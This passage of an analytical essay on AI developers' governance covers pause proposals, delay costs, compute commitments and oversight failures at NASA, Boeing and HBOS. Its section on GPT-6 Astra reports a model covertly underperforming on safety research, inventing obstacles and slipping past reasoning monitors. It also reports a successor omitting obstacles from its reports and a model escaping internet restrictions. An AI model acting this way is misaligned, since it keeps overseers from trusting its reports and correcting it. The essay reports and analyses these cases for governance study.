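Anthropic has since asked for a slowdown that would bind everyone. On 4 June 2026 it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to "slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes its argument that, without global coordination, companies would have to make hard safety decisions under competitive pressure. In September Amodei called for regulation covering every leading American developer. Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours. They gave up nothing by agreeing, since both developers in the game above would also say that they would like to end up with 3 each.

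Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's October prospectus treated slowing down as something for the whole industry, not something Anthropic would do alone. A month later, Amodei described two steps Anthropic was taking alone. The first is the six-week delay, which Anthropic will extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January. The second is a rule that staff must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though they may use it for safety work immediately. Amodei still rejects a full stop or pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". So in late 2026 Anthropic is willing to slow itself by weeks, but holds that any longer delay should apply to all its rivals too. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

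A private agreement between the companies might break competition law, which generally treats a deal between rivals to hold back their products as harmful. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even cooperation that clearly benefits the public. Felstead (2026) makes the same point about Anthropic's June proposal. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging the companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work and to let third parties verify it. Such a framework would let the companies see whether their rivals were complying, as cooperation in the repeated game requires, but it would not protect them from antitrust law. A statute would do both, which is a good reason for Amodei to prefer one.

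Critics suspect self-interest when AI developers ask for regulation. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle new companies and protect Anthropic, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings have often come close to a product launch or a fundraising event. A rule that benefits the companies asking for it can still protect the public, but the possible self-interest is a reason to let someone other than the leading developers write it.

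Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants developers to pause research as soon as possible and then try for an international agreement, or develop slowly and carefully if China refuses. If Lifland is right about the time needed, developers can accept delays of weeks mainly because such delays are too short to solve the problem.

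### What did the delays cost?

Developers' own delays are the best evidence of what they lose by holding back a model. The longest is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos. In an October statement quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a real loss if he is right, but the estimate is his own, and he made it while defending his company's record.

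The delay's financial effect is harder to judge. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, about 45% more than in the second. Mowshowitz thought this poor by the company's standards. He mentions the quality of its other models, customers' concerns about how one model retained their data, and possibly the time of year, any of which could have mattered more than the delay. Since revenue still grew this much in the three months after a long delay, it is not obvious that the delay hurt the company.

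OpenAI wrote that the stricter security it introduced after the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI also paused training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Yet GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, with limits on its most advanced cyber features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI that quarter. So OpenAI, which paused its training, did better for at least a few months than Anthropic, which said it didn't need to pause.

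It is too early to judge Anthropic's six-week delay, since a model that starts training in January could not reach customers for some time. Investors did not seem worried. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

None of these cases shows a lasting loss that an outsider could measure. The companies also selected these cases, and a developer will tend to delay when it expects to lose little by it, as with the GPT-6.1 Astra model that OpenAI withheld a few weeks after its last release. The delays lasted between a couple of weeks and four months, so they are very weak evidence of what a developer would lose by delaying for a year.

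### "No choice" and "too expensive"

A developer has no choice if waiting would ruin it, or if someone else would overturn the decision to wait. A developer that goes ahead for any other reason has judged the disadvantages of waiting too great, and whoever made that judgement is responsible for it. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before its listing, according to Mowshowitz, and had taken in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. It had also refused the Pentagon's terms when it expected to lose several billion dollars in revenue by doing so. A company in that position can choose to wait a few months for more tests. It may have good reasons not to, but someone has to weigh them.

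At OpenAI the chief executive or a delegate weighs them. At Anthropic, under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the safety case is good enough. Dropping the pause commitment needed the board's approval, because the board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees' consent is not required for policy changes, but it is required for a decision to go ahead that relies heavily on marginal risk. For such a decision, management must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals'.

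That last rule puts the race argument before people who can reject it, but they will still find it hard to judge. Management estimates how close the rivals are, how careful they are and what the company would lose from a month's delay, and directors have few ways to check these estimates. By the knowledge test, whoever makes them has most of the real authority over the decision. Directors could ask management to state the loss in weeks of lead and billions of dollars, and could also ask for an estimate from someone outside the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the real test of Anthropic's mission will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Directors can recognise that moment only if they know the cost.

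Some of the cost of pausing also comes from the company's own decisions. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay only if its sales keep growing quickly. These contracts, which its managers were free not to sign, might mean that Anthropic cannot now afford to pause for a year.

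## Can technical work settle a decision before anyone is asked to make it?

What a company has already built, bought or scheduled can narrow a decision long before anyone votes on it. This effect, called technical momentum, makes continuing easier than stopping. Anthropic, for example, would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft for computing power even if all its rivals closed.

The historian Thomas Hughes wrote about "technological momentum" in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Engineers at BASF had learned to run reactions at very high pressure to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. After the war they needed a new use for their skills and equipment, and in the 1920s they turned to making petrol from coal, although petrol from oil was much cheaper. By 1933 BASF was part of IG Farben, which had invested heavily in the process. IG Farben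 signed a contract with the Nazi government that guaranteed the price of the petrol, and Hughes thought the company's commitment to the process helped to explain the contract but did not make it inevitable. He later argued that people can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but that it has more influence on them once it matures.

### Why a late vote can come out differently

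Suppose training a model costs 1,000 and the company expects to earn 1,200 from it. The directors also expect the model to do 500 worth of harm outside the company.

| When the board first votes | Cost still to pay | Earnings minus remaining cost and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | 1,000 | −300 |
| When 80% of the money has gone | 200 | +500 |
| When training is complete | 0 | +700 |

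Directors who weigh all the costs and benefits, including the harm, should refuse before training starts and approve at either later point. Their decision changes because the money already spent is no longer a reason to refuse, even though nobody has misled them and the model is no safer. Whoever schedules the vote can therefore determine its outcome. But the harm is hardest to estimate before training starts, when refusing would cost least.

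Escalation of commitment is different because it involves a mistake. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part should get the first $10 million, learned that it had done badly, and then had another $20 million to divide. They gave their original choice about $13 million on average. Students who saw the same bad results but had inherited the choice from someone else gave it a little over $9 million. Staw argued that people put in more money to justify their own earlier decision.

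These were students with imaginary money, but Staw and colleagues later found something similar in Californian banks, which wrote off bad loans faster after their senior managers changed. In the example above, suppose the estimate of harm rises to 1,300 when the run is 80% complete. Finishing would now lose 300, so a newcomer would stop, but the executive who had championed the model might continue.

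That suggests a rough way to tell these pressures apart. If the reason to continue would disappear along with the company's rivals, the pressure is competition. If the reason would remain, and a newcomer with the same figures would also continue, the pressure is momentum. If only the people who started the project would continue, it is probably escalation. Altman and Amodei still run the companies whose strategies they chose, so escalation is a real possibility at both, but outsiders don't have the figures to show it.

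### Computing power bought years ahead

Anthropic's share prospectus gives the best public view of technical momentum at an AI developer. In the amended version of 10 November 2026, the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. It expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and the rest runs to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

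Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) describe the largest contracts and how Anthropic could leave them.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic walk away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | Five years from delivery, which began in 2026 | Only after a default |
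| Google | At least $121 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | May 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaches the contract or fails to deliver |

Not all of the $900.9 billion is firm. Infobae reports that about a quarter of a slightly earlier total, $213.8 billion, was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. But Anthropic must spend $110 billion with Amazon or pay the difference, according to Mint's *Explained*. Amazon has also agreed to lend it up to $15 billion, in instalments released as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to keep expanding on schedule,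 whatever its safety tests find.

Anthropic can still afford a short pause. At its third-quarter pace, it would take in about $67 billion a year, slightly less than the first year's computing payments. But it already had nearly twice those payments in hand, enough to cover them without selling anything, and it expected roughly $85 billion more from selling shares. The payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, so a long halt would be far harder to survive in 2029 than in 2027.

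The contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for chips, but not to train or release any particular model. It could use the chips to run its existing models for customers, and so far demand has exceeded its capacity. In the third quarter it bought $5 billion of extra computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Customers would probably lose interest in the older models once rivals had better ones, so competition still puts pressure on the company, but more slowly than in a race to launch first.

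Anthropic links its recent growth to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, so an order placed now relies on a forecast of what customers will pay for models that do not yet exist. Orders of this size almost certainly go to the board, which probably treats them as financial questions. They are also the directors' easiest chance to say how fast the company should go. When a particular model reaches them for approval, the company made much of that decision more than a year earlier.

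### Models that staff already use

A company's own staff usually get a new model before anyone decides whether to release it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. Staff who used the most capable one said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. People judge their own productivity badly, so the figure is weak evidence of how much more work they did, but it is better evidence of how strongly they would object to losing the model.

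Taking the model away would also slow the research. METR, an outside evaluation group, thinks AI probably caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement. If so, Anthropic would lose between a quarter and a half of its present pace without its AI tools. A release gate at public launch comes too late to prevent this dependence, because by then the model has been helping to build its successor for weeks or months. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before staff may use a model for that work adds a short gate earlier.

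Internal use also produces evidence. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after staff use revealed failures. It then wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and restored limited access. OpenAI took this as support for putting models into use gradually. That is reasonable up to a point, but the staff who find the faults are often the ones who need access restored.

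Customers also add pressure, because each new version changes what they expect of the next. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and a business that budgets for such cuts will notice if they stop. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose sales teams presumably also want new products to sell. There is little public evidence that any customer's needs determined a particular release date, so this is the weakest of the internal pressures.

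### What METR learned, and how long it took

An Anthropic director would have had trouble finding out how fast the company's research was speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks on the question in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR interviewed about 15 key staff, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and wrote roughly 100 pages. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. It also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers who it thought knew more about the subject than anyone else there.

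Few boards could spend 11 weeks on one question, but directors, unlike the public, can ask for the full version of a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That is a fair reason for keeping the details from rivals, but the redactions also mean that nobody outside can judge whether METR was right.

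In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample and the wording of the questions made the results nearly useless as evidence of overall risk.

The August report was more accurate, but Anthropic described the result differently to different readers. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97,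 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in July posed a low catastrophic risk, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in its amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models. Either basis is enough under its policy.

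Anthropic deserves some credit because it invited METR in, gave it unusual access and then reported crossing a line that it could have kept disputing. McCandlish had also promised, on the day METR published, to report where the company stood against its policy, so METR may not have caused the change. The August episode is still a warning for directors. The people who measured the speed-up worked for the company that would face extra duties if it crossed the threshold, and the public wording rested on a difference of 0.03. A director who had read only the public version would have thought the question settled. The directors presumably received the private version, but they would have needed to read it closely to see how close the "not yet" was to a "yes".

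### When a model does the safety research

The theory of rubber-stamping assumes that management knows the facts even when the board does not. That assumption is weaker when staff hand much of the testing to AI agents. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling the people who requested the work.

Researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra giving up on solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes the experiment that followed. OpenAI gave the model pairs of technically identical coding tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task looked like safety research, and about 16%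 when it looked like capability research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, and in most of the problem sessions that reasoning contained no obvious decision to hold back. The gap was still 4.7 points after OpenAI removed open refusals and every case where the reasoning did contain such a decision. It fell below one point only when OpenAI also removed every case where the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In everyday use by staff, Astra's reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. OpenAI thinks the true rate may be higher.

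The evidence points to excessive caution rather than a plan to obstruct safety work. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that instructions to be careful widened the performance gap by half. Many of the tasks involved work such as training another model to evade monitors, and an OpenAI employee described the model as uncomfortable with such work. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or influence decisions about its release, although it could not rule out motives that never appear in the model's reasoning. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that a well-aligned model would refuse openly.

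For anyone who relies on the results, an agent's reason for doing less work matters less than its failure to disclose it. Suppose a safety team asks an agent to run 50 tests, each with a 5% chance of exposing a particular fault. If the agent runs them all, there is about an 8% chance that the fault goes unnoticed. If it covertly works at five-eighths of the normal rate, it runs about 31 tests, and the chance rises to 20%. The team may still report 50 tests to the chief executive, who may honestly pass the figure to the board, and all of them would fail the knowledge test without realizing it.

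This can bear on a release. OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, according to IT之家, two weeks before it released Astra on 3 September. It is not publicly known whether the people who approved the release had heard about the problem, or how much of the safety work behind the release Astra had done. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that as models improve, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder", according to *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026).

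GPT-6.2 Astra seems no easier to oversee than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the newer model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI added safeguards and released it. Whoever approved the release at least had a written account of these problems, which may not have been true in September.

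### Runs and releases stopped late

Momentum does not always settle these decisions, since OpenAI stopped projects near their end several times in 2026. In August it paused a large training run it had already prepared, and Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying that AI safety "is more important than any company's momentum". In September, engineers stopped the run in which a model had got past its internet restrictions, more than two hours after monitors raised an alert, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after training it and planning an October release.

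The GPT-6.1 case is the strongest of these because OpenAI gave up a finished product it could have sold. Stopping at that point is the hardest to justify on the table's figures, and OpenAI did so because of faults that were well short of catastrophic.

However, OpenAI kept most of its investment in each case. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said from the start it would eventually release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run under new security requirements on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. It planned to keep refining the model underneath GPT-6.1, and GPT-6.2 was on sale by late November. Postponing a project this way loses some weeks of sales and research, whereas abandoning it would lose nearly everything it was expected to earn.

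OpenAI's executives were able to stop at a late stage, and did, when stopping meant a delay. That is good evidence against the claim that technical work leaves them no choice. It is much weaker evidence about what they would do if tests pointed to a fault that further training could not fix, when the company had already paid for the chips and staff were already using the model.

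## What do governance failures in other industries show?

AI developers rarely publish records of who knew what before a release. Investigators of disasters in spaceflight, aviation and banking have often obtained such records because they can question witnesses and collect memos and minutes. We can therefore compare formal and actual authority more closely in those cases than in most AI releases.

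### Challenger: advice that changed in half an hour

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets had failed in the cold. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA, the US space agency. Jesse Moore, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final readiness review and had the authority to stop the launch.

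On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes that evening's conference call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran Marshall's booster project, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data.

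Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch with photographs and a sketch of the joint until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said the company had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend launching.

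If Hardy meant what he said, those four managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their original advice, so they had real authority over it that night even though a contractor had no formal power to cancel a flight. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not do this because nobody could prove that the seals would fail.

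The dispute never reached the people with the authority to decide. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, chose not to pass it on. Late that night the two men phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to say that rough seas might stop ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the seals. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. They also had not known that in July 1985 Marshall had formally restricted launches because of the seals, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row.

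The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA would very probably not have launched Challenger if the officials who made the decision had known the facts. It found that managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol had reversed its advice against launching "to accommodate a major customer".

### Did anyone at NASA break the rules?

According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan read the Commission's report and expected to study a case of misconduct by "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after reading the archives. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, Vaughan (2015) argues that NASA and Thiokol staff had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal. She found that supposed violations had followed NASA's rules, according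 to *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account of her study by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance.

Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, study it and decide that the risk is acceptable. The next flight returns safely with slightly worse damage, and they compare it with the damage from the last flight instead of with the original design. Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep people from seeing what others know even when nobody hides anything.

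Some of the Commission's evidence supports Vaughan. Aldrich testified that the booster project no longer classed damage to the seals as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have alerted his office. Even Boisjoly had accepted that NASA could keep flying in warmer weather, and objected only to launching at temperatures for which there was no data. Mulloy told the Commission that the argument the night before launch was a matter for his level, because the launch broke no written criterion.

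The Commission's account better explains that evening, when Thiokol's managers gave way to a customer. But the Commission may have been too confident that higher officials would have stopped the launch if the objections had reached them. William Lucas, Marshall's director, had no formal place in the launch decision but learned at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had advised against launching below 53°F. He then saw Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch and raised no objection. If everyone above Mulloy had also come to see damaged seals as routine, more of them might have reacted as Lucas did.

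The shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank damaged a wing, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) described the same pattern, since foam may have come loose on every earlier mission. Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, so it isn't independent support for her account.

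Boisjoly told the Commission that the cold was "away from goodness" but admitted he had no figures showing how much it raised the risk. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in April 2025. They felt that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company relied on its measurements instead. When people have to prove a concern they cannot yet quantify, it is easy to overrule them.

### Boeing: a regulator that relied on the company's staff

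Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, new software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had the authority to refuse to approve the aircraft or to ground it. Boeing's board and executives could also have stopped production or redesigned the software.

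In September 2020 the Democratic majority of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, which the committee's Republican leaders did not endorse. The investigators found that Boeing had in effect made many of the decisions that the law gave to the FAA, which let selected Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the MCAS flight-control software went wrong in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

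Boeing had also made a commercial promise that narrowed its choices. It had told airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if that turned out to be wrong. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to describe MCAS as a small addition to an existing system. Its contract went further than the one in the 30 May example, which fixed the launch date, because it made one answer to a safety question much more expensive than the other.

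Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737 MAX, asked the head of the 737 programme in mid-2018 to halt production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing changed the software. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, after most other countries had done so. The FAA had the authority to ground the aircraft and a written estimate of the danger, so ignorance does not explain the delay.

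### The Caremark duty

Boeing's shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. They relied on a 1996 Delaware case about Caremark, a healthcare company, in which the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal compliance reaches the board.

In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court explained that directors are liable for breaking this duty if they make no effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. In both cases they must have known they were failing to do their job. A director who made an honest effort and missed something is not liable, so such claims are very hard to win.

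A 2019 case made it somewhat easier for shareholders to sue directors for failing to oversee their company. Three people had died after the ice cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria. The company followed some food safety rules, but its board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make an effort to monitor the risk central to their company's business.

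In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn applied this reasoning to Boeing. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that internal safety reports went to managers but not to the board. They also alleged that the directors treated the first crash largely as a publicity and production problem. Zurn let the case go ahead because these claims, if true, could make the directors liable on both grounds. She had to assume at that stage that they were true, and the directors settled before a trial could test them. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience.

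The ruling matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because Delaware law covers both. A board that never asked about model safety would be in a poor legal position, whatever its charter said about benefiting humanity. But the duty mostly requires directors to set up a way to be informed about safety. A board that receives a full safety report, discusses it and approves a dangerous release has probably met it.

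The duty also works best where there are laws for the company to break. Boeing and Blue Bell both operated under detailed safety regulation. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed similar claims against Citigroup directors who had missed the danger of the bank's mortgage investments. The judge distinguished misjudging a business risk from ignoring illegal conduct. If a developer released a harmful model without breaking any law, its directors could argue that their case was closer to Citigroup's than to Boeing's or Blue Bell's. Any money that shareholders win goes to the company, not to the people it harmed.

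### HBOS: risk managers whom the bank could ignore

HBOS, a British bank formed in 2001, came close to collapse in 2008. Lloyds TSB took it over, and the government put £20.5 billion into the combined group. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards examined the failure in *'An accident waiting to happen'* (2013). The board could have limited the bank's lending, and a group risk director was supposed to challenge it, but in effect the chief executive's plan for rapid growth and the heads of the lending divisions determined how much risk the bank took.

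Parliament's inquiry found that the group risk staff had lower status than the divisions they were meant to check, and that successive risk directors lacked the independence to do the job. Each division's own risk staff worked for its managers. The corporate division lent heavily to property companies and took stakes in businesses it also lent to. Between 2008 and 2011 the division wrote off £25 billion, about a fifth of the loans it held in 2008.

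HBOS had committees, regular papers and a board with respected members, but the inquiry described its governance as "the triumph of process over purpose". Although the outside directors received information regularly, few knew enough about corporate banking to see the dangers in a growing loan book. The Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, had raised concerns in the early 2000s but later focused much of its attention on the bank's models for calculating capital.

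Former executives blamed HBOS's failure on the closure of the markets where it borrowed. If they were right, a stronger risk department could have done little more than make the bank less dependent on those markets. The inquiry concluded that the bank's loan losses were so large that it would probably have failed even if those markets had stayed open. A second review, published by the UK's financial regulators in 2015, also held the board responsible.

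Accounts of the best-known warning conflict. Paul Moore, who was in charge of regulatory risk at HBOS, told members of Parliament in 2009 that the bank had dismissed him after he warned that its sales culture was out of control, and had replaced him with someone who had no experience in risk management. HBOS denied this and cited a KPMG review that had not upheld his claims. KPMG was also the bank's auditor, so its review did little to settle the matter. The inquiry based its findings about the risk department on evidence of how the department worked over several years, so they do not depend on Moore's account.

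OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness on paper, because the chief executive appoints its members to one-year terms. The HBOS case is a reason to watch what happens to people who give unwelcome advice, including whether they keep their jobs and whether their advice changes any plans.

### Ben & Jerry's: rights that depended on the owner

Unilever agreed by contract in 2000 that the directors of Ben & Jerry's could overrule it on the brand's social mission. Independent directors held nine of the 11 board seats. Fried and Reiter explain that these directors could also block the chief executive from licensing the brand in ways they reasonably thought would damage its integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations, and appointed the chief executive, who managed all the staff.

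This arrangement worked without a public fight for about 20 years. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would conflict with the mission, and Unilever left the factory open. This account comes from a lawsuit the board itself later filed. If it is accurate, the directors changed a commercial decision without going to court.

A 2021 dispute over sales in Israel showed how much Ben & Jerry's directors depended on Unilever's cooperation. When they announced an end to sales in the Israeli-occupied territories, the chief executive, who controlled the website, added a sentence saying that the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The directors had to send their objection to a television network. They sued over Unilever's 2022 deal with the Israeli licensee only after the deal had closed.

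In a December 2022 settlement, Ben & Jerry's directors won some concessions from Unilever, which promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. Unilever refused to approve the groups she picked, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. The directors sued again that year. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which the brand had supported for decades, saying the foundation's trustees had resisted an audit.

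Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting time already served. This removed Mittal and two others, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* that Magnum called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement".

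On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the second lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The directors were therefore responsible for the mission but could not sue in the company's name to defend it. The judge let them challenge the new eligibility rules and pursue the missed payments on their own behalf, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Whether Magnum was entitled to remove them is still undecided. By October the board had five members, and the founders were exploring a sale of the company to its employees, which Magnum opposed, according to Mint's *Ben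 & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand*.

### Is Ben & Jerry's a fair comparison with OpenAI?

Fried and Reiter call directors of this kind "self-appointed mission guardians" and argue that those at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI caused "double trouble" by harming or endangering investors and achieving the opposite of what they wanted. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had thought Altman could not lead the company safely, but Altman is still there and the directors who cared about safety have gone.

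Ben & Jerry's directors did not control the whole company and could not choose its chief executive, but OpenAI's directors did and could. OpenAI's directors lost because staff and Microsoft could leave. Nobody at Ben & Jerry's needed to threaten to leave, because Unilever already controlled the staff, the money and the website. Anthropic's Trust falls between the two, as it can elect directors but does not run the company, and shareholders can override it.

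The claim about harm to investors is weaker than it looks. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period in 2021, but the company also published disappointing results at about that time. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure separates the effect of the boycott from that of Unilever's other problems. Fried also discloses having served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes, so their account calls for some caution.

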